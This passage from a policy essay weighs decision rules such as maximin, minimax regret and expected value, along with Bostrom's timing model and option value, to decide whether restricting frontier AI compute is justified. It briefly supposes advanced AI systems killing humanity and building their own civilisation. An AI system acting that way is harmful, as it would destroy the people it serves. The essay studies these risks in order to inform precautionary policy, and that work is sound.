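- *Little care for the gains forgone.* She cares relatively little about anything above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
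- *An unacceptable worst outcome.* The options she rejects could end in something she can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic. Rawls regarded maximin as a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and thought the case for it was strongest when all three conditions hold to a high degree.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. He thinks climate change also meets his principle's conditions, because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could afford to cut emissions. Opponents of climate measures can accept the principle and argue that one of its conditions isn't met.

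*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, denies that his principle captures our intuitions about precaution and argues that a handful of practices from navigation do so better. That may be true of precaution in general, but for an advocate of compute limits it would be enough if maximin were sound under Gardiner's conditions and AI met them.

### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

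The threat from AI counts as realistic if a credible causal account of it is enough. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, objects that any threshold of plausibility depends on probabilities. A 0.01% chance of a nuclear accident might be tolerable while a 0.001% chance of a new pathogen escaping is not, and setting those two thresholds requires numbers. The philosopher David Resnik, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, instead judges plausibility by the scientific arguments for a hypothesis, such as its coherence and its fit with precedents. On his account, a plausible threat may still be one that almost certainly won't happen. His approach can be used to decide which threats to consider, but not how much to spend on each.

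The condition about probabilities is partly met, since estimates of the risk from AI exist but have no track record.

Maximin requires that the worst outcome be unacceptable, as human extinction clearly is, and that the cautious option guarantee an acceptable minimum. A compute restriction can't guarantee one, because a developer might train a dangerous system in secret, or better algorithms might make the limit obsolete. Phillips-Robins makes the same point about pandemics. No available policy eliminates the worst case, so maximin can't help us choose among policies that only make it less likely.

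The hardest condition to meet is that people care little about the possible gains. Many people expect advanced AI to bring new medicines and much greater wealth, and a patient with an incurable disease cares a great deal about a possible cure.

The economist Jonathan Aldred offers a reading that would avoid this problem. He takes caring little for the gains to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. The size of AI's benefits then stops mattering. But like other rules that reject trade-offs, this reading would justify giving up any benefit for a tiny reduction in the chance of catastrophe.

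How much people care about further gains also depends on what they already have. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) imagines a society in which everyone lives to 300 and a risky technology might extend life to 400 or 500. Hardly any added risk would be worth taking there, but the risk would look far more attractive if people lived to 30 and the technology might get them to 40 or 50. The supplier states are rich, and many of the people whose access they would limit are poor, so a Dutch minister may sincerely care little about gains that matter a great deal elsewhere.

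A narrower restriction more easily meets the condition that people care little about the gains they give up. If supplier states delay only the largest new training runs and leave existing models in use, people give up only what the next models would have added during the delay. Many would care fairly little about a three-month wait, but almost nobody would care so little about a permanent ban. Gardiner's principle therefore supports short, narrow restrictions much better than a permanent global cap.

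### Sunstein on Knightian uncertainty

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein defends worst-case reasoning for some situations in which regulators cannot assign precise probabilities to outcomes. He thinks nobody has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. He distinguishes pure uncertainty, where regulators know nothing about the probabilities, from bounded uncertainty, where they know a range.

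Regulators can sometimes avoid the problem with break-even analysis. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. For the same reason, they shouldn't ban a technology that costs society $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. The method fails when the ranges overlap, as when both costs and benefits could be anywhere from zero to $900 billion, or when the possible harms include human extinction. The debate about frontier AI looks much more like these last cases.

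Another option is to treat all the outcomes as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, since a lack of information is no reason to think the probabilities are equal. The probability of catastrophe would also depend on how people divide up the outcomes. It would be one half if they list only "safe" and "catastrophic", but one third if they split "safe" into "useful" and "disappointing".

He then considers four objections to using maximin under uncertainty, from the weakest to the strongest.

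One objection is that the argument is trivial, because if avoiding a possible catastrophe costs $1, everyone should pay, and they don't need a principle to see that. Sunstein largely accepts this objection. Real precautions are expensive, so the interesting question is whether maximin (choosing the option with the least bad worst case) still makes sense when people care about what they give up.

Economists objected to Rawls that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. Someone following it would refuse a 99.9999% chance of great wealth because of a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. Sunstein replies that this example supplies probabilities, and under pure uncertainty there are none. He concedes that the objection can work when uncertainty is bounded and the whole range of probabilities is low, for example between 0.02% and 0.05%.

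One objection is that uncertainty does not exist. Milton Friedman argued that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, because their choices imply one. Phillips-Robins applies this to officials, who cannot avoid choosing because doing nothing is also a choice. Sunstein answers that one could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors respond to cars and strangers, yet the dogs still face real uncertainty. Sunstein seems right. Governments have to act on something, but that doesn't make the probability implied by their choice informative.

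*Pure uncertainty is rare.* Regulators can usually give a range for a risk, such as 1% to 5%. Sunstein agrees, but says that exotic cases do arise and that we are living with some of them.

His own proposal is to ask how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. If one option is worth either 10 or −5 and another either 15 or −6, maximin selects the first. That is a poor choice if the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters and 15 is much better than 10, but a good one if the step from −5 to −6 is a matter of life and death. Regulators can therefore roughly weigh gains against losses without probabilities, provided they know roughly how much worse one outcome is than another.

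The same comparison can also favor taking a risk. If a technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst lose $10 million, maximin requires a ban, but Sunstein would consider *maximax*, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome. He also warns that a society facing many possible catastrophes could spend everything on preventing one of them and have nothing left to address extremely bad harms that have a 90% chance of happening.

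Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains do not differ hugely, and precautions are not too burdensome. In the hardest cases, no simple rule works and people have to use judgement. But he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable against a catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as an example. He accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions as a result.

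That concession to the case for restriction is significant but limited. AI fits his conditions for maximin poorly, because the possible gains with and without it differ hugely. His conclusion therefore rests on judgement, and it makes strong measures against AI reasonable but not obligatory. He also doesn't say which measures he means.

### How this fits with his earlier attack

Sunstein's support for strong measures is consistent with his earlier work. He argued in 2003 that precaution forbids every option, but *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005) offered a replacement, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. Under it, regulators who face catastrophic risks and cannot assign probabilities to them might do best to identify the worst scenarios and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of them. Any serious harm could trigger the rule he criticized, but the replacement applies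 only to catastrophes, so job losses or higher prices caused by a regulation no longer count against that regulation in the same way.

Sunstein has since used the name Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle for rules of this kind, which vary in strength. Modest forms require some extra aversion to catastrophe, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. Under such a form, a government might pay 75 units, but not 5,000, to remove a danger with an expected cost of 50. A form based on maximin has no such limit, and he associates it with elaborate steps against horrific risks of unknown probability.

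Sunstein remains wary of the form of the precautionary principle based on maximin. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule in general "a terrible idea" for regulation because it will probably reduce well-being. He allows exceptions where the worst cases are very bad and fairly probable, or improbable but terrible, though maximin adds little there because ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also favour eliminating them. His other exceptions are Knightian uncertainty and "fat tails", distributions in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. He also asks regulators to consider "miracles", small or unknown chances of enormous benefits, alongside the worst cases.

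### A payoff table

A small example shows how much the choice of policy depends on the rule. Suppose supplier states can either restrict frontier compute or not, and unrestricted AI will be either safe or catastrophic. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| Option | AI would be safe | AI would be catastrophic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not restrict | 100 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | 10 | 10 |

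Under *maximin* the states compare −1,000 with 10 and restrict.

*Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between the payoff received and the best payoff available in the same circumstances. Restricting compute when AI would have been safe gives a regret of 100 − 10 = 90. Not restricting when AI is catastrophic gives a regret of 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so restricting is the minimax-regret choice.

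Calculating *expected value* requires a probability. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, leaving compute unrestricted is worth 100 − 1,100*p*, and restricting it is worth 10. The states should therefore restrict compute if *p* is above 90/1,100, or about 8.2%. Leaving compute unrestricted is worth 45 if *p* is 5% and −10 if *p* is 10%, so they should restrict it only in the second case. In the survey of AI researchers, 5% and 10% were the median answers to two wordings of the question. World policy in this example would therefore depend on the wording, which helps explain why people want a rule that doesn't use probabilities.

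A compromise is to use probabilities but give extra weight to bad outcomes. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two grounds for worst-case reasoning. *Ambiguity-aversion* means assuming unfavourable probabilities when nobody knows the true ones. *Risk-avoidance* means giving worse outcomes more weight even when their probabilities are known, though the worst case need not get all the weight. Buchak thinks risk-avoidance is the better foundation for precaution.

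One simple version weights the better outcome by the square of its probability. With a 5% chance of catastrophe, the good outcome gets a weight of 0.95² = 0.9025 and the catastrophe gets the remaining 0.0975, almost double its real probability. Leaving compute unrestricted is then worth about −7, so the states should restrict it, although under ordinary expected value they should not at the same 5%.

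### Catastrophes on both sides

In the table, a restriction is always safe, but it could lead to a war over chips or leave the world without advanced AI during a pandemic that nothing else could stop.

| Option | AI would be safe | AI would be catastrophic | Restriction would be catastrophic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do not restrict | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Restrict | 10 | 10 | −1,000 |

The verdicts change as follows:

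| Rule | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin | Restrict | Tie, since both worst cases are −1,000 |
| Minimax regret | Restrict | Do not restrict, since the largest regrets are 1,010 and 1,100 |
| Expected value, 5% chance of AI catastrophe | Do not restrict | Do not restrict |
| Expected value, 10% chance of AI catastrophe | Restrict | Restrict only if the chance that restriction is catastrophic is below about 2% |
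| Squared weights, 5% chance of AI catastrophe | Restrict | Restrict only if that chance is below about 0.9% |

Phillips-Robins thinks such cases are common. Research on new pathogens might stop the next pandemic or cause it, and AI might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity. So precaution can still forbid every option, even when it applies only to catastrophes. Gardiner's conditions don't solve this problem, because if a restriction could also end in disaster, no option guarantees an acceptable minimum.

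The results are also sensitive to the value assigned to war. Both maximin and minimax regret favor restriction if war counts as −900 because more people would survive it, but they oppose restriction if war counts as −1,001. To get an answer from either rule, a government would have to compare very precisely the severity of two disasters it has never seen.

A restriction that simply fails raises a different problem, which a puzzle from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson illustrates. A lake is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, or might make no difference because the lake will recover or die anyway. The lake's death counts as −12, and the chemical's side effects on animals as −5.

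| Option | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favors doing nothing, because the worst result of treating the lake is a dead lake and poisoned animals. Minimax regret favors treatment, since the largest regret is 5 for treating the lake and 7 for not treating it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson thinks maximin gives the precautionary answer here. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret, partly because it gives some weight to forgone benefits and can favor a precaution that may not work.

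A compute restriction may fail in the same way. If a secret project causes the catastrophe anyway, the world suffers both the catastrophe and the burdens of the restriction. That is slightly worse than the catastrophe alone, so maximin would count against the restriction even if nobody expected a war. An advocate who relies on maximin therefore has to claim that the restriction will certainly work, which no advocate can show.

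### What could break the tie

When two options have equally bad worst cases, a natural extension of maximin is to compare their next-worst outcomes. In the example with catastrophes on both sides, the next-worst outcome is 100 without a restriction and 10 with one, so the extension recommends not restricting compute. Worst-case reasoning would then support whichever option has the larger ordinary benefits.

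Severity might break the tie in favour of restriction, but only for someone who thinks it unrealistic that a war or an avoidable pandemic would kill everyone. The same condition applies to a threshold set at extinction.

Comparing likelihoods is more promising. Supplier states may have good reasons to think one catastrophe more likely than the other even if they cannot estimate the probability of either. Making this comparison means abandoning the assumption that nothing is known about the probabilities, but that assumption was already doubtful.

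Supplier states can also change the options. Selling chips to any buyer that accepts inspection, the policy that passed Steel's consistency test, makes both war and an avoidable pandemic much less likely than a ban would. If those dangers become too far-fetched to meet Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic, the table no longer includes them and returns to its simpler form. The worst-case argument therefore depends heavily on how supplier states design and enforce the restriction.

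### Unpleasant surprises

The tables so far list every outcome, which real governments can't do. Grant and Quiggin (2012) base a case for precaution on this limitation in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*. They think Sunstein and most other participants in the debate wrongly assume that decision-makers can consider every possibility.

In their model, a person sees only part of the decision she faces and discovers further possibilities as she goes along. She can't list what she has missed, but if she has repeatedly discovered possibilities she had overlooked, she can infer there are probably more. She can also judge that some actions are familiar enough to hold few surprises.

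If most surprises are unpleasant, an analyst who considers only the known risks will underestimate the harm from the less familiar action, and a precautionary rule can correct that bias. She can't prove this using her own model, in which any rule other than maximising expected payoff looks useless or harmful. She adopts the rule because she has missed things before.

Grant and Quiggin state the rule in two forms. The strong form rules out any plan that is open to unfavourable surprises, though they admit it can be too conservative. The modified form allows such a plan if it includes a fallback that limits the damage.

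Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, show how to put the idea into figures. They add a "residual state" to the list, standing for everything nobody has thought of, and give it a weight between 0 and 1. Nobody knows the payoffs in that state, but a decision-maker may be willing to set limits on them. She should choose the safer option if

*weight of the residual state* × *smallest advantage of the safer option there* ≥ *advantage of the riskier option in the known states*.

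In the simple payoff table with a 5% chance of catastrophe, leaving compute unrestricted is better by 45 − 10 = 35. Suppose the residual state has a weight of 0.1 and restriction would be better there by at least 400. The weighted advantage of restriction is then at least 0.1 × 400 = 40, which is more than 35, so the supplier states should restrict. If restriction might be better there by anything from 100 to 2,000, the weighted advantage ranges from 10 to 200. There is then no definite answer, because that range includes values both below and above 35.

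Dominitz and Manski also tried weighting the outcomes in maximin by how seriously to take each state, and found that this can fail badly. If every payoff is positive before weighting, an impossible state, which gets zero weight, scores zero for every option. That state then becomes the worst case for every option, so all the options tie.

The argument from surprises depends partly on the claim that AI's surprises will mostly be bad. Developers have a strong incentive to find and advertise benefits, so the effects nobody has listed may well be mostly harmful. But Sunstein's miracles would be surprises too, and science has produced many pleasant ones.

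The other claim is that the results of developing AI are harder to predict than the results of restricting it. This is plausible for a modest licensing scheme, because governments have long experience with export licences, while nobody has experience with machines more capable than people. It is less plausible for a worldwide ban on frontier training, which would also be new. The modified form of the rule also fits licensing well, because it would allow a large training run in a sealed facility that can contain a failure and forbid one without such containment.

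### When to stop investigating

Someone who takes unknown dangers this seriously may find it hard to stop seeking more information and decide. Munthe calls the missing information a *knowledge gap*. A decision-maker has to choose whether to tolerate the gap or delay while trying to close it, and how many resources to devote to that. For ordinary risks, institutions settle this with rules, such as those on what evidence a regulator requires before it licenses a drug. The rules may be somewhat arbitrary, but at some point making a decision matters more than being a little more certain.

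That reasoning seems to fail when human extinction is at stake. More certainty always looks worth having, so each existential risk could absorb all the world's time and money. If supplier states restricted compute until they understood the danger well enough, they might never find a reason to lift the restrictions.

Munthe compares reasoning from the worst case to Pascal's Wager and says that people who want urgent action on existential risks should explain either where to stop or why they do not attend mass. Häggström had replied that existential risks have much better evidence behind them than threats of hell, and that he asks only for moderate efforts. Munthe answers that any evidence threshold is arbitrary until we settle how much effort a threat deserves, and that the call for moderation also needs a justification. Häggström is right that the evidence separates AI from invented threats,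 but this shows only that AI deserves attention. It does not settle Munthe's question of how much attention it deserves.

Steel's efficiency requirement favours the least burdensome way to reach a given level of protection, but it doesn't set that level. Munthe suggests looking for an option that is *good enough*. In a range of ten policies, the first might be to use a technology at once and the last never to use it, with increasing amounts of research in between. If the middle policy is good enough, doing less research is irresponsible and doing more is very hard to justify. The standard has to be absolute, because one that rose with the stakes would lead back to the black hole, but Munthe admits that nobody has worked out what it should be.

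He slightly prefers the practical solution of deciding when a precaution will end before starting it. People are reluctant to begin large projects without a concrete plan, and once they have begun, they keep finding reasons to continue. Choosing an end point in advance helps with both problems, even if the exact point is somewhat arbitrary.

The proposals for compute differ on when restrictions would end. Amodei's waiting period has an end date, which an agency could postpone. MIRI's draft treaty might last until researchers agree on how to align superintelligence, which may never happen. A fixed date is also risky, because a restriction might lapse while the threat was as serious as ever. Supplier states could reduce that risk by agreeing beforehand which findings would justify an extension and how many extensions they would allow.

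## The benefits a restriction would delay, and the value of waiting

If advanced AI would cure diseases, some people will die during a restriction who would otherwise have lived, and the longer the restriction lasts, the more of them there will be. Whether the delay is justified depends largely on what researchers learn in the meantime.

### Lives lost to delay

During the calls for a moratorium in 2023, someone on Twitter asked its supporters to think of people with terminal illnesses who could not wait. The journalist Kelsey Piper took this objection seriously in *The costs of caution*. About 150,000 people die every day, and sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of those deaths. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and AI that could do their work might add the equivalent of hundreds of millions more. A cure for cancer that people now expect in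 2200 might then arrive within years. Piper's own grandparents are in their nineties, and faster AI development may be their best chance of living much longer. She still wants development to slow down, because the risk of an irreversible catastrophe seems too high to her.

Matthew Barnett (2026; not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) weighs the same losses in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* and wants AI to go faster. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because AI-driven medicine might save nearly a billion people who would otherwise die in those years. He thinks the real choice is closer to the second because he believes extinction is very unlikely and delay would hardly change the odds.

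He also argues that the danger and the benefits come from the same abilities. An AI that could kill everyone with molecular machines could use similar machines to cure ageing, so people who take the danger seriously should take the cure seriously too. That seems right about what AI could do, but less so about timing, because a cure, unlike a catastrophe, has to pass trials and reach patients.

### Bostrom's timing model

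In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) quantifies the argument, counting only the interests of people already alive. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, who may die in surgery but will certainly die of the disease without it.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). With it, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

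(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%. Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting either risk. The model allows only two choices, launching now and never launching, and almost anything beats never when the prize is 1,360 extra years.

His next model adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which the risk declines. His formula implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

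(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch should happen at a risk of about 19%. That means waiting eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and launching at once if it starts at 5%.

The extensions change these answers in different directions. The table shows the best delay when research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Each of the last two rows also includes the changes from the rows above it.

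| Model | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic timing model | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of distance | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years |
| People are also averse to gambling with their lifespans | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Waiting longest makes sense when safety research moves at a moderate pace. An early launch makes more sense if the research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done.

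Bostrom also drops the assumption that research goes at a steady pace. He expects a burst of progress once a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself instead of extrapolating from weaker ones. In one scenario, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then at 25% for a year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause then usually lasts between a few months and a few years, and it comes at the end of development. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, a restriction on today's training runs would come too early, when each month of delay reduces risk relatively little.

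### How much depends on the death rate

These results assume a death rate that is probably too high. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, notes that about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%, not the 2.5% assumed here. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) People can have 40 years left on average even though only 0.75% die each year, because most deaths come late in life. A model with a constant death rate spreads those deaths evenly and so exaggerates how many people would die because of a short delay.

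With 0.75% in Bostrom's basic formula, people should launch at a risk of about 6% instead of 19%. If the initial risk is 20%, the best wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since the people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged, but it still shows that "wait a few months" is not a robust answer for moderate risks.

Bostrom also assumes that nothing else will greatly lengthen life in the meantime. He tests this by supposing that ordinary medicine cuts death rates as far as superintelligence would. In one scenario with a 50% initial risk, the best pause then grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though he thinks it more plausible if superintelligence is decades away.

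The model also may not describe what people want. Carlsmith points out that if it did, people should be obsessed with staying alive until superintelligence arrives, and hardly anyone is. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the push for faster AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries about being killed by AI before he reaches 65.

Even on Bostrom's assumptions, people's interests differ. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they have reason to prefer an earlier launch than healthy people in rich countries do, and the supplier states are among those countries. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

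### A break-even sum

A simpler calculation avoids most of these assumptions. Delaying AI by a year moves all its later benefits back by a year, so it costs the lives that AI would have saved in one year. If only living people count, the delay is worth it when

fall in the probability of extinction > (yearly deaths ÷ world population) × fraction of deaths AI would have prevented.

Sixty million deaths a year among 8 billion people is 0.75% of the population. If AI would have prevented half of those deaths, a one-year delay has to lower the probability of extinction by about 0.38 percentage points to offset them, for example from 5% to just over 4.6%.

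By this calculation, Matthew Barnett is right about both of his examples if AI would prevent most deaths. The deaths caused by a one-year delay are equivalent to at most 0.75 points of risk, so a ten-point reduction would justify the delay. For a ten-year delay the figure is up to 7.5 points, so a one-point reduction would not justify it, though it would if AI would have prevented less than about 13% of deaths. His figure of nearly a billion lives also looks high, because about 600 million people die from all causes in a decade at the current rate.

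The fraction that AI would prevent is very uncertain. A commenter on Piper's essay objects that researchers are often not the bottleneck, citing the covid vaccine, which took little time to design and much longer to test, make and distribute. Such a lag doesn't by itself make delay less harmful. If a cure arrives ten years after the AI that finds it, postponing the AI by one year still postpones the cure by one year. Delay does less harm only if something other than AI is holding the cure back and can improve in the meantime. An example from Matthew Barnett suggests this is common. More medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they depended on other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium.

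### Life-years and future generations

Counting deaths treats the loss of a 90-year-old's last months as equal to the loss of a child's whole life. Counting years of life corrects this, but the result depends on what AI would do for people. The table assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that AI helps all of them equally.

| What AI would do | Loss from a year's delay | Loss from extinction | Fall in risk needed |
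| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add ten years to each life | 600 million life-years | 400 billion life-years | 0.15 points |
| Raise life expectancy to 1,400 years | 84 billion life-years | 11.2 trillion life-years | 0.75 points |
| Double the quality of life but not its length | 8 billion quality-adjusted years | 640 billion quality-adjusted years | 1.25 points |

If medical progress is modest, delay does little harm because those who die waiting are mostly old and would have gained little. If AI ended ageing, the answer would return to 0.75 points, because a 90-year-old would then have as much to lose as anyone. The bottom row is higher because everyone, including those who survive the delay, goes without a better life until it ends. General prosperity may therefore be a stronger argument against restriction than medicine.

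Counting future generations changes the answer much more. Bostrom estimated in an earlier essay, *Astronomical Waste*, that humanity's descendants could number far more than 10²³. If so, almost any reduction in the probability of extinction would justify a year's delay.

Matthew Barnett has two replies. The first is that nobody can predict effects over millions of years, and nobody would accept an argument based on such effects for going to war or changing housing policy. That is a good reason to distrust most forecasts about the far future, but extinction is one of the few events whose long-term effect on humanity is easy to predict. The second is that, unlike an asteroid, AI systems that killed humanity would probably survive and build a civilisation of their own, so the disaster would be the death of eight billion people and not the loss of all future life. This reply works only for someone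 who values a future of AI systems about as much as one with human descendants.

Someone who cares mainly about future people still shouldn't wait forever, because another disaster could end humanity during the delay. Carlsmith puts the risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other non-AI dangers at about 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would remove all of that risk, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Combined with the calculation for living people, this puts the required cut between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year. Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

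*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the same two kinds of risk and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. With Carlsmith's 0.1%, and research that removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the AI risk falls to about 1%, because another year of research would then remove only 0.1 percentage points. Concern for future generations therefore justifies a much stricter standard than Bostrom's 19%, but not a demand for zero risk. Carlsmith criticises advocates of restraint who would wait for a formal proof of safety, because they ignore what is lost with each further year of delay.

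### Irreversible harm

These calculations treat delay as a way to make AI safer, but delay can also help people find out whether AI is dangerous. Sunstein has a separate principle for this, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators who face an irreversible loss of uncertain likelihood should be willing to give up something to keep their options open until they know more. The value of keeping a choice open is called *option value*.

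Sunstein draws on work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who considered whether to log a virgin redwood forest. Logging is irreversible, while preserving the forest this year leaves people free to log it next year. If they may soon learn more about what the forest is worth, preserving it is worth more than today's best estimate. They should give up some of the benefits of logging now to keep that flexibility, but no more than the flexibility is worth. This limit makes the principle much less demanding than maximin, which sets no limit on what they should give up.

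Sunstein recognises that irreversibility alone is weak grounds for precaution. Every death is irreversible, including that of a patient who was waiting for a cure, and money spent on a useless precaution can't be recovered. Extinction is different because of its scale and because nobody would be left to make a different choice later.

### When waiting pays

An invented example shows how option value works. Suppose an advanced AI system is worth 1 if it is safe and −20 if it is not, and there is a 4% chance that it is not. Building it now is worth

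0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 20 = 0.16.

A government could instead make the developer wait. Waiting loses 5% of the value, but if the system is dangerous, tests reveal this with probability *q*, and then nobody builds it. The danger goes unnoticed with probability 1 − *q*, so waiting is worth

0.95 × (0.96 − 0.8(1 − *q*)).

| Chance that waiting reveals a danger (*q*) | Value of waiting | Value of building now |
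| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.152 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.228 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.532 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.912 | 0.16 |

Waiting is worthwhile once *q* exceeds about 1%. If nobody learns anything during the delay, *q* is 0, so a pause with no research programme only loses value in this example, however frightening the danger is.

The 1% threshold for *q* is so low partly because building now is barely worthwhile. If the chance that the system is dangerous were 1% instead of 4%, building now would be worth 0.79, and *q* would have to exceed about 21%. The formula also reduces the harm from a catastrophe by 5%, along with the benefits. If delay reduced only the benefits, the original threshold would be 6% instead of 1%.

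The example also leaves out false alarms. Suppose tests catch half of all dangerous systems but wrongly flag some safe ones, which nobody then builds. Waiting is still worthwhile as long as the tests flag fewer than about 41% of safe systems. If they catch only 5% of dangerous systems, the limit falls to about 3%. A government that bans anything a weak test flags could easily do worse than one that doesn't test.

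The example also leaves out rivals who build the system during the delay and disasters caused by the restriction itself. It assumes the chance of danger is known to be 4%, though nobody knows the actual figure. But it also leaves out the possibility that researchers fix a dangerous system, which would make waiting more valuable.

### What people would learn

The result depends on *q*, which nobody has measured. Carlsmith describes several uses for the time, some of which need much more of it than others.

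The usual proposal is for people to use the extra time for alignment research, but the researchers are few and slow, so a hard problem could take them a very long time. AI could do the research much faster, and Carlsmith thinks this is the most promising option. It requires capable models and a lot of compute to run them, and researchers first have to make the AI safe enough to trust with the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares favour enhancing human intelligence, which would probably take more than a decade, since the enhanced people would have to be created and then do the research. Governments could also use the time to prepare their institutions for advanced AI.

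Research by AI is best suited to a delay of a few years, but a crude compute restriction could prevent that research. If safety researchers can't get chips or study the strongest models, *q* may fall close to zero. A restriction justified by option value should therefore reserve compute for safety work and give researchers access to the systems under test.

Bostrom's model with safety tests gives some idea of what such information could be worth. His tests are weak and usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still help in all eight of his scenarios, though by less than 4% on his measure of value. In one scenario, the average risk at launch falls from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it rises slightly because people whose systems pass can launch years earlier. He adds that tests are valuable only if the results can change what decision-makers do. A government that has already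 decided to lift the restriction on a fixed date, or never to lift it, gains nothing from testing.

Matthew Barnett doubts that anyone learns much by waiting. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because many people used them, problems appeared and engineers fixed them. He sees the same pattern in language models, which have become better at doing what users want. His argument, like the case for waiting until harm has been shown, holds for existing models, whose failures are mostly small, but not for a system whose first serious failure could kill everyone.

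Carlsmith's view that the early years of a delay would cut the risk enough to justify the delay seems plausible, because researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first. But it is a judgement about research that hasn't happened yet. Bostrom expects easy progress only once the advanced system exists. If he is right, a two-year delay could be worth a lot just before launch but rather little now.

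### Training new systems and using existing ones

A limit on training delays only the benefits that the next models would add. People can still use existing models to design drugs, write software and teach, and engineers can keep learning from their mistakes. A limit on use takes away benefits that people already have, which is a much more certain loss.

Suppose wider use of existing models would prevent 5% of deaths and the next generation would prevent another 20%. To break even, a one-year limit on training would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.15 percentage points, or by about 0.19 points if it also blocked wider use of existing models.

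Existing models can also make a longer delay less harmful. If they help doctors lower death rates or governments stop pandemics, fewer people will die during the delay. Bostrom and Carlsmith both accept that this strengthens the case for waiting. Some advocates of restriction hope that narrow tools can deliver most of what people want from AI. Carlsmith suspects this is too optimistic. Matthew Barnett rejects it, arguing that general-purpose agents would speed up medical progress the most for the same reason they are dangerous.

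Supplier states can't easily limit the training of new models by refusing to sell chips without also limiting the use of existing ones, because the same chips often do both jobs. An embargo would slow a foreign hospital's use of an existing model along with a foreign laboratory's attempt to train a new one, and would hit hardest in countries with few data centres of their own. Licences could separate the two by allowing buyers to run approved models but not to train beyond a threshold. However, buyers could still use their compute to run AI systems that do AI research. A government worried about AI speeding up AI development would have to restrict that use too, while leaving room for the safety research that the delay is meant to allow.

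### Whether a restriction can be undone

Option value favours the choice that people can reverse. In principle that is the restriction, because governments can lift a compute limit but nobody can undo extinction, though a restriction is only partly reversible in practice.

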